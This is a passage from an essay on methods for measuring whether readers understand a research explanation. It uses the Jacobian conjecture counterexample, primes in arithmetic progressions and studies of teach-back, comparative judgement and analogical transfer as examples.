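Fixing the resultant also makes the map reversible near every point. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only a little, and because L and Q now share no root, it stays clear which roots came from L. Nearby pairs therefore have different products. This also explains the 1,300 coefficients, because a map that is reversible near every point has a determinant that is never zero, and a complex polynomial that is never zero must be constant.

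The five coefficients a to e satisfy one equation, so they form a four-dimensional space. The conjecture requires a space that becomes ordinary four-dimensional space after a change of coordinates, and this one does not. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has 1 as its coefficient of s²t, which adds the equation ad + bc = 1. If a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c, so b and c are free. If a is zero, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c are both 1 while d and e are free. The slice therefore contains a flat plane for each value of a. Tao shows that these planes fit together smoothly into ordinary three-dimensional space, with polynomial coordinates.

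In Alpöge's variables, those coordinates are a = x, b = 1 + xy and c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z. The mysterious third formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is 2ac, twice the coefficient of s³ in the product. The coordinates also explain the three points. Their common image stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, whose factors are t, s − t/2 and s + t/2, and each point corresponds to choosing a different factor as L.

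### Reciting the map and rebuilding it

A reader could learn Alpöge's three formulas and three points by heart in an evening and write them out on a blank page. It would be a complete and correct disproof of the conjecture, so the key has to separate it from a rebuilt argument. One possible key, out of 20, is:

| What the reader produces | Marks |
|---|---|
| The conjecture, and what a counterexample has to do | 1 |
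| A map that is many-to-one for a clear reason, such as a cubic's three factors | 5 |
| A condition that removes the scaling | 2 |
| Why the map is reversible nearby, and so has a constant determinant | 4 |
| The slice, with a proof that it is ordinary three-dimensional space | 4 |
| The explicit formulas and the three points | 2 |
| A correct account of what the source leaves unexplained | 2 |

Reciting the map and stating the conjecture earns three marks. A reader who rebuilds everything except the formulas gets 18, and could work out the formulas with some patience. The equivalent coding task is to write a program that takes a cubic and returns every pair of factors whose product is that cubic and whose resultant is 1. It should find three pairs if the roots are all different, one if exactly two coincide, and none if all three do. Someone who can predict the results for repeated roots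 before running the program has understood what the resultant is for.

The last row of the table is there because Tao admits a gap in his own understanding. There are three essentially different ways to take the slice, and only one works. He can prove that it does with the calculation above, but he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. A reader who reproduces the calculation and admits that the choice of slice still looks like luck should get full marks. If a reader confidently offers a reason instead, the marker should check it carefully, because it didn't come from Tao.

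The key also needs a date, because an answer that was complete in July would now be missing a general theorem that fills the gap. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) proved it in August in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. For a given L, the resultant and the coefficient of s²t are both linear in Q's coefficients. The slice is ordinary three-dimensional space when exactly one L, ignoring scaling, makes these two expressions proportional. Here, that L is the one with a = 0.

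Other people have reached the map by different routes. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the example without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he starts from x + x²y + x³z. This polynomial factors into x and 1 + xy + x²z, and no component of a reversible polynomial map can be factored like that. He then looks for two other components that make the determinant constant, choosing the simplest option at each step, and arrives at essentially Alpöge's map. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, develops David Speyer's idea of sweeping out the tangent lines of a curve, several of which pass through a typical point, and then changing coordinates to make the determinant constant.

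A marker with only Tao's version in mind would fail both. Yet a reader could follow all of van den Essen's algebra without learning that the map is three-to-one because a cubic has three roots. The marking key therefore needs to give the essential step for each route. Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui (2026) briefly state Tao's in *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*: a point of the space is a cubic with one root marked, and the map discards the marking.

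No one should write an answer key from a single explanation without checking it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the map and openly leave the coefficients unexplained. But they wrongly say that the two-dimensional case is settled, so a marker who relied on their paper would penalise a reader for correctly saying that it is open.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

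Computers checked the counterexample almost immediately. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm that the determinant is −2, that the three points share an image, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. A reader can accept all of this and still see the counterexample as a miracle. The machine check removes any doubt about whether the map works, which may be enough for a reader who only wants to use the result, but it doesn't give her the cubic or its roots.

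Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, described his own experience of this position in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026). In the games he studies, separated players who share entangled quantum particles answer a referee's questions. The problem is to determine how quickly the players' chance of winning many games at once falls as the number of games grows, if they cannot always win one. In 2016 Yuen proved a polynomial rate of decay and left open whether the rate is exponential. OpenAI's proof that it is exponential starts from where his paper ended, so few people could have been better prepared to read it.

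On 2 August Yuen wrote that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a version in Lean, but that he did not yet understand it. He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding." He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would try this approach, whether some wider theory makes it obvious, or what else it could prove. In terms of the seven types, he might have found the local answers in an afternoon, but not the holistic ones. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found its answers frustrating.

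He also complained that the write-up covers the standard setup at length, then introduces what he considers the crux, a transformation that aligns the quantum states, deep in the fourth section and without comment. An examiner who allocated marks by pages per step would give most of them to the standard setup. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what the crux is, preferably before seeing any of the explanations under test.

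Proof assistants could still help with the marking. If a reader writes her reconstruction in Lean or Isabelle, the software can check whether each step follows, although a marker has to judge whether she found the crux. But she has to write it herself. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge AI assistance with their formal proof, which is fine when the aim is to establish a theorem, but in a test of understanding the marker would be grading the AI's work instead of the reader's.

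### Does reconstruction just reward memory?

People can reproduce a proof from memory alone, which is a serious problem for this test when the proof is short and readers are tested soon after reading it. The proof about triadic primes is only a few lines long, and a student with a good memory could reproduce it, including the crux, without understanding any of it. Tao's argument is harder to memorise whole, but many textbook proofs are short enough.

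A delayed test helps because exact wording tends to fade from memory. It can also reveal differences that an immediate test misses, as it did with Alcock's e-Proofs. A reader who remembers only that the map forgets a root may be able to work out the resultant and the slice again, while one who memorised the formulas could get stuck after forgetting a single coefficient. Readers who expect the test can still rehearse during the delay, so it is better not to tell them what it will contain.

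Examiners can also change the notation. In the Jacobian case, they could ask for the same argument with the coefficient of st², rather than s²t, fixed at 1. Swapping s and t turns one problem into the other, so a reader who understands the slice will see that b now plays the role that a did. They could then ask what goes wrong if the coefficient of s³ is fixed instead. The equation becomes ac = 1, so a varies but is never zero. In ordinary three-dimensional complex space, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so this slice is not ordinary space. This two-line answer isn't in Tao's post, so readers can't recite it from there.

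Prior knowledge is harder to rule out than memory. Van den Essen rebuilt the map using only the map itself. If he had read an explanation first, it would have seemed a great success. A reconstruction shows that a reader understands the argument, but not where she learned it. Before crediting the explanation, an examiner needs similar readers who worked from the original, and a record of how long each group took.

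Readers asked to rebuild an argument know which one the examiner wants, even after a delay and in new notation. Researchers usually have to notice for themselves that an old idea applies to a new question. Testing whether readers can do this requires a transfer problem, such as constructing a map for which a typical output comes from four inputs instead of three.

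## Can readers explain the idea to someone else?

In a teach-back, a listener can ask the reader why a step in a proof is there and what would happen if it were different, which she never has to explain when she rebuilds the proof alone.

### How a teach-back works

The proof about triadic primes, which leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, is again the example. The reader studies the proof, hands it back, and then has ten minutes to explain it to someone who knows what a prime is but has never seen this argument. The listener lets her finish, then asks questions from a prepared list, such as why the product leaves out 3, or whether the same argument works for monadic primes, which leave remainder 1.

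The proof doesn't work for monadic primes. Suppose 5 were the only monadic prime. The corresponding number is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is monadic, but 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors are triadic. The product of two triadic numbers is monadic, so there is no contradiction. There are infinitely many monadic primes, but proving it takes a different construction. A reader who has memorized the original proof may well say it works here too, because the algebra looks so similar.

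A scorer who doesn't know which text the reader studied then marks a recording against a list of required ideas. Here the list might have four: a finite list leads to a contradiction, no prime on the list divides M, monadic factors alone can't produce a triadic number, and the 3 has to stay out of the product. The scorer could give two points for an idea the reader raised herself, one for an idea she gave only when questioned, and none for a missing or wrong idea. The reader loses no points for skipping the expansion of (4j + 1)(4k + 1), since a good explanation leaves out what the listener can fill in.

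The listener's manner can affect the result. In *Explaining to the Bored Audience Promotes Learning-by-Teaching*, 138 college students explained material to a real audience that gave either positive or bored feedback. Positive feedback made the students less anxious but increased their cognitive load, the demand on their working memory. Listeners in a trial should therefore practise reacting the same way to every reader, and they shouldn't know which text a reader has studied.

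### Patients explaining their instructions

Teach-back is best known from medicine. A nurse who has explained a new drug asks the patient to say in his own words what he will do at home. If he gets it wrong, she explains it another way and asks again until he gets it right. The *Teach Back Guide* (2025), written for clinicians, cites "Closing the loop", a 2003 study of how physicians talked to diabetic patients who had trouble understanding health information. The word has also been used in education. According to *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)*, "teachback" was one of the techniques in a theory of learning that Pask, a British cybernetician, set out in 1975.

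Clinicians need such a check because they overestimate how well they explain. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could state it correctly. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises against asking "Do you understand?", because patients tend to say yes whether or not they do. It also tells clinicians that they are checking their own explanation, not testing the patient. A trial of a research explanation likewise checks the text.

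In the medical version, the nurse keeps explaining until the patient succeeds, so nearly everyone passes in the end. In one study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 86 per cent of 42 patients with lung disease could use an inhaler correctly after one round of teaching, and all of them could after two. To measure an explanation, a trial should therefore score the reader's first attempt, before anyone corrects her. The number of further rounds she needs is also worth recording, as a rough measure of how much the text left unexplained.

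Reviews disagree about how much teach-back helps patients. Talevski and colleagues judged it effective in 19 of 20 studies, but they rated only four as high quality, and the outcomes ranged from recall to happiness. In one study of 209 emergency patients, those who did a teach-back recalled 82 per cent of their discharge instructions, while the others recalled 70 per cent. In another study of 171 people with type 2 diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall but made no difference two weeks later.

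Recent reviewers have been more cautious. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The reviewers had moderate confidence that programmes with a teach-back helped parents give the right dose of medicine, and low confidence that the programmes improved parents' knowledge. Several programmes also included picture instructions or dosing syringes, which may account for some of the benefit. One trial isolated teach-back by adding it to visual instructions on how much toothpaste to use, and found no significant difference. Şenol and colleagues also report that a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge in trials with adult patients and their carers.

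These trials all test whether teach-back benefits patients, so they provide little evidence about how accurately it measures understanding. AHRQ warns that many patients who correctly state how much medicine they will take make mistakes when asked to measure it out. Similarly, readers of research could easily describe a method correctly and then fail to apply it.

### Picking the better of two explanations

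An expert needs some time to write a list of required ideas, and has to write a new one for every new result. The list can also penalise a good explanation that takes a route the expert didn't foresee. Comparative judgement avoids both problems. Experts compare many pairs of explanations and pick the better one in each, without a marking key. The method rests on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one against a standard. Most of us, for example, can tell which of two parcels is heavier more reliably than we can guess the weight of either.

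A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, each explanation has a score, and the scores determine how likely one is to beat another. If explanation A has score a and explanation B has score b, then

**P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)**

If two explanations have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the judges' choices, so two explanations can be placed on the same scale even if no judge compared them directly.

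In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2019) used comparative judgment to assess students' summaries of proofs. In the first study, undergraduates read Cantor's proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. For any proposed list, the proof constructs a number *b* that differs from each entry in at least one digit. The students then had ten minutes to summarise the proof in no more than 40 words. Eleven judges, ten doctoral students in mathematics and one recent graduate, compared the 143 summaries in 1,573 pairs. A typical choice took about 22 seconds, so the judging took less than ten hours, or about four minutes per summary.

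The judges were fairly consistent. The scale had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no noise. When researchers randomly split the judges into two groups and calculated scores separately for each, the two sets of scores had a median correlation of 0.73 across 100 splits. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.69. By the formula above, a summary that scored one standard deviation higher than another would win about 84 per cent of the time.

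The scores agreed much less well with other measures, correlating at only 0.28 with a multiple-choice test on the same proof. This was partly because of the test, which was so hard that students averaged about four right answers out of twelve. The researchers kept the seven questions that were most consistent with one another, but even these had a reliability of only 0.61. The standard correction for noise in both measures raises the correlation to only about 0.39. Choosing a correct answer and writing a good summary may be different skills, in which case it would be wise to test both in a trial.

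Davies repeated the task with a proof that there are infinitely many primes and another that every third Fibonacci number is even. Davies concluded from all three proofs that the scores reflected understanding of the particular proof and were unrelated to broader measures of mathematical performance. Such scores would be very useful in a trial, because a score that mostly tracked general ability would hardly change when the text did. But the first study supports Davies's conclusion only weakly, because the scores correlated with students' course marks at 0.23, nearly as strongly as with the test on the proof itself.

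There is better evidence that the judges rewarded the right things. Two researchers coded the summaries for fifteen possible items of content, such as whether the student mentioned b. On the summaries they both coded, their agreement was 0.88, measured by kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. For example, if two scorers each find the crux in 80 out of 100 explanations, we would expect them to agree on 68 by chance. If they agree on 90, that is 22 more than chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is about 0.69. A kappa of 0.88 is therefore high, and it suggests that scorers can also mark a list of required ideas reliably.

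The judges preferred summaries that mentioned b and those that said b was missing from the list. They gave no significant credit for saying that there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1. They picked out the crux without being told what to look for. Eight of the fifteen content items together accounted for half the variation in the scores.

Style may account for some of the rest. In *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, Davies and Jones (2021) interviewed mathematicians about their choices and found that the mathematicians often judged the summaries by the conventions of proof-writing. A student who understood the proof but wrote informally could therefore lose marks.

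Davies's students also had the proof in front of them while they wrote, and nobody questioned them, so the task was easier than a teach-back. Judges could also compare teach-backs, preferably from transcripts so that a confident voice doesn't sway them. AI systems might compare them too, if their choices matched those of experts. Explanations from readers of both texts should go into one pool without labels. But comparison only ranks the explanations in the pool, and all of them might be bad. The examiner can find out how many readers met the criterion by adding a few explanations that experts have already agreed barely meet it.

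### When the listener has to learn

In a stricter version of the test, the reader explains the idea to a second person, who has never seen the text and may not look anything up, and that person takes the test. If the reader's explanation sounds good but leaves out the crux, it might satisfy a scorer who already knows the proof and fills the gap without noticing. A newcomer can't fill the gap so easily, so the omission should show in her answers.

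People don't have to be experts to teach what they know. *Examining the Academic Effects of Cross-Age Tutoring*, a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which older pupils taught younger ones, found small to moderate academic gains for both groups. But those tutors had presumably known their material for some time, while a reader in a trial may have learned the idea only hours earlier.

Testing whether readers can teach an idea takes many more people than testing the readers directly. Suppose a new explanation improves readers' understanding by half a standard deviation, and a listener's score correlates at 0.5 with the understanding of the person who taught her. The expected difference between the two groups of listeners is a quarter of a standard deviation. Testing readers directly would take about 63 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing listeners would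 take about 250 pairs per group, or a thousand people in total. Playing a recording of each reader's explanation to several listeners would reduce the noise, but the listeners could no longer ask questions. Testing listeners takes too many people for most research topics, though it might suit an idea that thousands of students need to learn.

### Sounding as if one understands

A reader can do well in a teach-back by repeating good sentences from the text. AHRQ warns clinicians about patients who parrot their words, but it lets patients consult a handout as long as they don't read it aloud. In a test of a research explanation, the text should be out of sight, and the listener should ask some unscripted questions. If the reader says that monadic numbers are "closed under multiplication", the listener can ask her to say it without that phrase, or to try it with 5 and 9. The listener should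 be especially suspicious of technical terms, because jargon easily hid the gaps in Cruz and Lombrozo's circular explanations.

When questions are unscripted, some readers will get harder ones than others, and a sympathetic listener may give hints. The listener can therefore ask everyone the prepared questions first, and scorers can mark those answers separately.

Some people are also better at explaining than others. Assigning readers to texts at random keeps this from favouring either text on average, but it still adds noise. Researchers can reduce this noise by having everyone explain something unrelated beforehand that they already know well, such as how to do long division, and then adjusting the teach-back scores for the result. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36 per cent of the variance, and the trial needs about 64 readers for every 100 it would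 have needed otherwise.

Readers of an elegant explanation can repeat its phrases, so they may score higher than readers of a clumsy paper who understood just as much. Random assignment and a speaking test don't correct for this, because the fluency comes from the text. This is a serious risk with apparent distillations, which are often very quotable. The unscripted questions are the main protection against it.

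### The explainer learns too

Explaining an idea to someone improves the explainer's understanding of it. This is a bonus for a clinician, but in a trial the test changes what it measures. *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) separates three stages that may each contribute: preparing to teach, giving the explanation and interacting with the listener. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* describes one theory, that explaining helps because explainers have to select the important information, organise it and connect it with what they already know.

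Preparing to teach and teaching both improve learning enough to bias a badly designed trial. In *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, compared with people who only studied, those who prepared to teach learned 0.35 standard deviations more and those who also taught learned 0.56 more. If only the readers of a new explanation did a teach-back, they might do half a standard deviation better on later tests, even with an explanation no better than the old one. That gain is slightly larger than what the Harvard physics students gained from working on the problems themselves.

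Much of the learning benefit of teaching seems to depend on expecting to teach. Kobayashi (2024) combined 39 studies and found that teaching after study improved learning by 0.48 standard deviations among people who had expected to teach, but had an effect indistinguishable from zero (−0.02) among those who hadn't. This suggests telling readers about the teach-back only after they have finished the text. Doing so also keeps them reading as they normally would, since a reader preparing to teach may work through a bad paper more carefully than usual.

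A surprise teach-back could still teach readers something. Kobayashi's average includes written teaching, and talking to a person may help more. According to *Interactivity*, students in one experiment who explained material to a partner face to face did better on both near and far transfer problems than students who explained it to themselves. Writing for an absent reader seems to help less. *Learning by creating teaching materials* cites a meta-analysis by Ribosa and Duran that found a gain of only 0.17 standard deviations from producing teaching materials. It also criticises their choice of studies. Some of the comparison groups had also practised recalling the material, which is a good way to learn.

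The safest plan is to run the teach-back after every other test. If a delayed test has to follow, both groups should do the teach-back. Even then, readers of the worse text may partly catch up because they may have more left to learn from explaining the idea, and the delayed test would then understate the difference between the texts. An examiner with enough readers can randomly assign half of each group to the teach-back, then compare the texts on the delayed test using only the other half.

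### Tao's rule for authors

Tao's rule is that authors should publish only what they can give an expert talk on, which makes the talk a teach-back for authors. The talk must also be correct and credit earlier work properly. Tao would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete. Some people submitted AI-generated proofs to the Erdős problems site while admitting that they couldn't check them. Under Tao's rule, they would have had to wait until they could give such a talk.

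A talk can reveal things that a paper doesn't. Nobody can present every step of a long proof in an hour, so the speaker has to decide what matters, much as Davies's students did with their 40 words. Tao complains that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the new ones. A speaker who did the same would probably struggle to answer questions afterward. The questions matter more than the talk, because the author could rehearse a script written by an AI. Tao also mentions *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, which might suit such a test if its referees could question the speakers.

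If the author passes a teach-back, that shows that at least one person understands the result, but not that anyone could learn it from the paper. The author may have spent months on the problem and still have written it up badly. Readers would have to do their own teach-backs before anyone could say that the paper had reduced research debt.

The rule could also delay useful results. If Alpöge couldn't yet have explained why the Jacobian counterexample worked, a strict rule would have kept it from the people best placed to find out, including Tao. Tao's word "incomplete" suggests a milder rule, under which authors may release a result they can't explain if they label it incomplete. Journals could then reserve full credit for results that somebody can explain.

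Either version would move some interpretive labour from readers back to authors. To meet the strict version in October, OpenAI would have needed someone who could give an expert talk on each of its 372 families of results. That would have slowed the release considerably, but Yuen could have asked a person about the quantum proof instead of ChatGPT.

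## Can readers use the idea on a problem the text did not solve?

In a transfer test, readers study an explanation and then try a problem that the text never mentions. They need the text's idea to solve it and must work out for themselves how the idea applies. Memorising the text's best sentences can prepare a reader for a teach-back, but it helps much less with a transfer test.

Using the idea on a new problem is probably the best evidence of understanding that an examiner can get in an afternoon. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer*, point to studies in which two ways of learning produced equally good results on a memory test but quite different results on a transfer test. *Learning and Transfer*, a teaching resource from California State University, Northridge, gives the example of asking students whether an artificial artery would have to be elastic. Students who have only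 memorised that arteries are elastic have little to go on, while those who know what the elasticity is for can consider whether something else might do the same job.

### Near and far

A transfer problem is near if it resembles the text's own case and far if it doesn't. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes an early theory in which near transfer is from one school task to a very similar one, and far transfer is from school subjects to life outside school. By that standard, almost any problem within a research field is near.

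Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, replace the single scale with nine dimensions. Three describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle; the change in performance, such as greater speed or a better approach; and how much she has to remember without help. The other six describe how far the test is from the setting in which she learned. For someone who has just read a proof about prime numbers, they might look like this:

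| Context | A nearer test | A farther test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another proof about primes | A proof about polynomials |
| Physical | The room where she read the text | Her own office |
| Temporal | The same afternoon | A month later |
| Functional | An exercise for the examiner | A question in her own research |
| Social | Working alone, as she read | Working with colleagues |
| Modality | A written answer | A computer program |

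Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci blame the lack of progress on comparisons between studies that tested different kinds of far transfer, and they think estimating a single effect size for it is misguided. A claim that an explanation improves far transfer therefore means little until the examiner says what changed between the reading and the test.

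### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known transfer experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

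In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), some people first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general divides the army and sends a small group down each road, so that they all arrive together. In one experiment, students who read this story were told it might help with the doctor's puzzle, and 76 per cent of them proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, against 8 per cent of those who read no story. Another group read a version in which the general divides the army in the same way, but to put on a parade for a dictator. Only 49 per cent found the solution. The general's method was the same, but it no longer solved a problem like the doctor's. A paper that presents a method without the difficulty it overcomes may be harder to use for the same reason.

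In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a study of memory, and then tried the puzzle. When Gick and Holyoak mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and perhaps only one of those had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so most of the students without a hint had the idea in memory but did not notice that it applied. In another experiment, students read only the fortress story, and 43 per cent found the solution before a hint and 76 per cent by the end. The difference between that 43 per cent and the earlier 3 out of 15 was not statistically significant. These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison of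 people with and without a hint, and also found that the hint helped.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people try the puzzle without a hint and then again with one. To succeed the first time, a person has to notice the analogy and apply it, while after the hint she only has to apply it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint, they find it hard to retrieve the earlier problem from memory.

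Readers who have just finished a text know that the examiner expects them to use it, so testing them immediately gives them a hint. To find out whether they would notice a use for the idea without that hint, the examiner can wait a week or two and mix the problem in with unrelated ones. The examiner can then tell anyone who fails which text to think about and let them try again. Readers who succeed only on the second attempt have learned something, but they would probably miss chances to use the idea in their own work.

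### From Euclid's primes to primes of the form 4k + 3

An examiner has to name the crux of an explanation before writing a transfer problem. Take Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ were all of them. Multiply them together and add 1. Dividing this number by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so none of them divides it. But it must have a prime factor, so the list was incomplete. The crux is to use the list to build a number whose prime factors cannot be on it.

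The next step is to change the problem enough that readers can't just copy the text. Earlier, the proof about triadic primes, those of the form 4k + 3, was the text itself. For a reader who has seen only Euclid's proof, it makes a good transfer problem. If she copies Euclid exactly and her list contains only 3, she gets 3 + 1 = 4 = 2 × 2, which gives her no new triadic prime. She needs something like

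**N = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1**

where the list now contains only triadic primes. Each of them divides N + 1, so none divides N. But N is itself triadic, so, as in the earlier proof, it must have a triadic prime factor, and that factor isn't on the list. Starting with 3 gives N = 11, and starting with 3 and 7 gives 83, both of them new triadic primes.

Wrong answers to this problem can also show partial understanding. A reader who proposes 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1 has ensured that no prime on the list divides her number, but not that the number has a triadic prime factor. If 3 is the only prime on the list, she gets 13, which is prime but not triadic. She has understood half of the crux and should get partial credit.

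The examiner should first try the problem on people who resemble the intended readers but have not seen the text. The tumour puzzle works well partly because only 8 per cent of people solved it without the story, which left plenty of room for improvement. The problem about triadic primes might work for people who know only school algebra, but it would be useless for mathematicians, because most of them met it as students.

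A good transfer test also includes a boundary case, where the idea looks as if it should work but doesn't. The examiner can ask whether 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1 proves that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. It fails when the list contains only 5, because the number is 21 = 3 × 7 and neither factor has that form. But if the list contains 5 and 13, the number is 261 = 3 × 3 × 29, and 29 is a new prime of the right form. A reader who happens to try that list may conclude that the method works. To get full marks, she has to explain that nothing guarantees a factor of the right form.

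A test without boundary cases would reward readers who apply a new idea to everything. Gick and Holyoak found some evidence that people do misapply ideas. In one experiment, they asked people to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the doctor's. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten then suggested spreading the radiation over time, which doesn't help because the healthy tissue still gets as much radiation as the tumour. Only three of the other 21 made the same suggestion. People chose their own answers to the first problem, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it looks as though some people carried over an idea that no longer worked.

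The examiner also needs to know the idea's limits. *Primes in Certain Arithmetic Progressions* (Murty and Thain, 2006) discusses Murty's earlier result that proofs in Euclid's style exist only for remainders whose square leaves remainder 1 on division by the same number. For primes of the form 4k + 3, the remainder is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so such a proof exists. For primes of the form 5k + 2, the remainder is 2, and 2 × 2 = 4 leaves remainder 4 on division by 5, so no such proof exists. There are infinitely many of these primes, but an examiner who used them as another variation would be asking readers for a Euclid-style proof that doesn't exist.

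### Learning the next thing

By Murty's rule, primes of the form 4k + 1 do have a proof in Euclid's style, but it needs a fact that most readers of Euclid's won't know. Conrad, in *Square Patterns and Infinitely Many Primes*, uses facts of this kind to adapt Euclid's argument. The one that helps here is that if an odd prime divides a number of the form x² + 1, the prime has the form 4k + 1. So the reader can square the product before multiplying by 4:

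**N = 4(p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1**

N is x² + 1 with x = 2p₁p₂…pₙ. It is odd, so all its prime factors have the form 4k + 1, and none of them is on the list. If the list contains only 5, N is 101, a new prime of that form.

Few readers would discover the fact about x² + 1 during a test, but the examiner can give it to them and measure how long they take to repair the proof. Bransford and Schwartz argue for tests like this. They call the usual kind of transfer test "sequestered problem solving" because it cuts people off from books, colleagues and feedback, much as a court isolates a jury. They want researchers to also test "preparation for future learning", by measuring how well people learn something new when they have resources to learn from. Schwartz has illustrated the difference with a question about what causes the seasons. An examiner can demand an answer on the spot or give people a day to learn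 it.

The two kinds of test can give quite different results. Bransford, Schwartz and two colleagues asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to write a plan for saving the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups wrote badly inadequate plans, which gave little sign that the extra years of education had helped. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children tended to ask how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students were much more likely to ask about ecosystems, predators and whether the threats had changed, so they seemed better prepared to learn how to save eagles.

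Bransford and Schwartz also describe an experiment of their own on teaching theories of memory. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter that described the same experiments and explained the results. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data did much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which worked with the data twice but heard no lecture, did very poorly. If the researchers had tested only that group, they would have concluded that studying the data didn't help students learn.

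An examiner can compare two explanations by giving both groups of readers the same short follow-up text and testing them on it. A third group should read only the follow-up, to show how much the explanations contributed. This test is close to how research debt hinders researchers in practice, since they often learn an idea in order to read the next paper that uses it.

The Jacobian counterexample offers a good follow-up problem. In Gao's account, most outputs of the map correspond to points in a plane, and each preimage of such an output (an input that the map sends to it) corresponds to a line through the point that touches a certain curve. The points where these lines touch the curve are given by the roots of a polynomial, which is a cubic for Alpöge's map and a quartic for another map in the same paper. If two roots coincide, both preimages disappear. A reader who has learned from Tao's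 version why an output has only one preimage when its cubic has a double root should soon see that an output has two when its quartic has one double root. Someone new to the subject would presumably need longer.

### Multiplying by a cubic instead

The same counterexample can supply a research-level transfer problem. The most natural is to build a map in which a typical output has four preimages instead of three. According to Gao, the mathematician Gallagher found a construction for every number of preimages from three upwards the day after Alpöge's announcement. That is too much to expect from readers in an hour, so the examiner needs a smaller question.

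In a post on his blog What's new, Tao multiplies a linear form L by a quadratic and fixes their resultant at 1. Suppose we instead multiply L = as + bt by a cubic, C = cs³ + ds²t + est² + ft³, and again fix the resultant at 1. How many pairs (L, C) give the same typical product?

The obvious answer is 4, because the product is now a quartic, which typically has four different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L. The same reasoning gives the right answer of 3 in Tao's case, but only because fixing the resultant there leaves no freedom to rescale L and the quadratic. The reader has to check whether that is still true for the quartic.

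Multiplying L by λ and dividing C by λ leaves the product unchanged. The resultant of L and C is

**a³f − a²be + ab²d − b³c**

Each term of the resultant contains three coefficients from L and one from C, so rescaling multiplies the resultant by λ³ × (1/λ) = λ². With a quadratic, each term has two coefficients from L, so the factor is λ² × (1/λ) = λ. If the resultant is initially r ≠ 0, the equation in Tao's version is λr = 1, which has one solution, while the equation in the new version is λ²r = 1, which has two solutions with opposite signs. Each of the four choices of L therefore gives two pairs, and the answer is 4 × 2 = **8**.

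The quartic st³ − s³t illustrates the extra pairs. It is the product of s and t³ − s²t, whose resultant is 1, since a = 1, b = 0 and f = 1. It is also the product of −s and s²t − t³. For this pair, a = −1 and f = −1, so the resultant a³f is again 1.

A reader who remembers only that a cubic has three factors will probably answer 4. To get 8, she has to understand the resultant's role in the argument. The examiner can then ask about a second factor of any degree m. There are m + 1 choices of L and m − 1 choices of λ, which makes m² − 1 pairs, or 15 when the second factor is a quartic.

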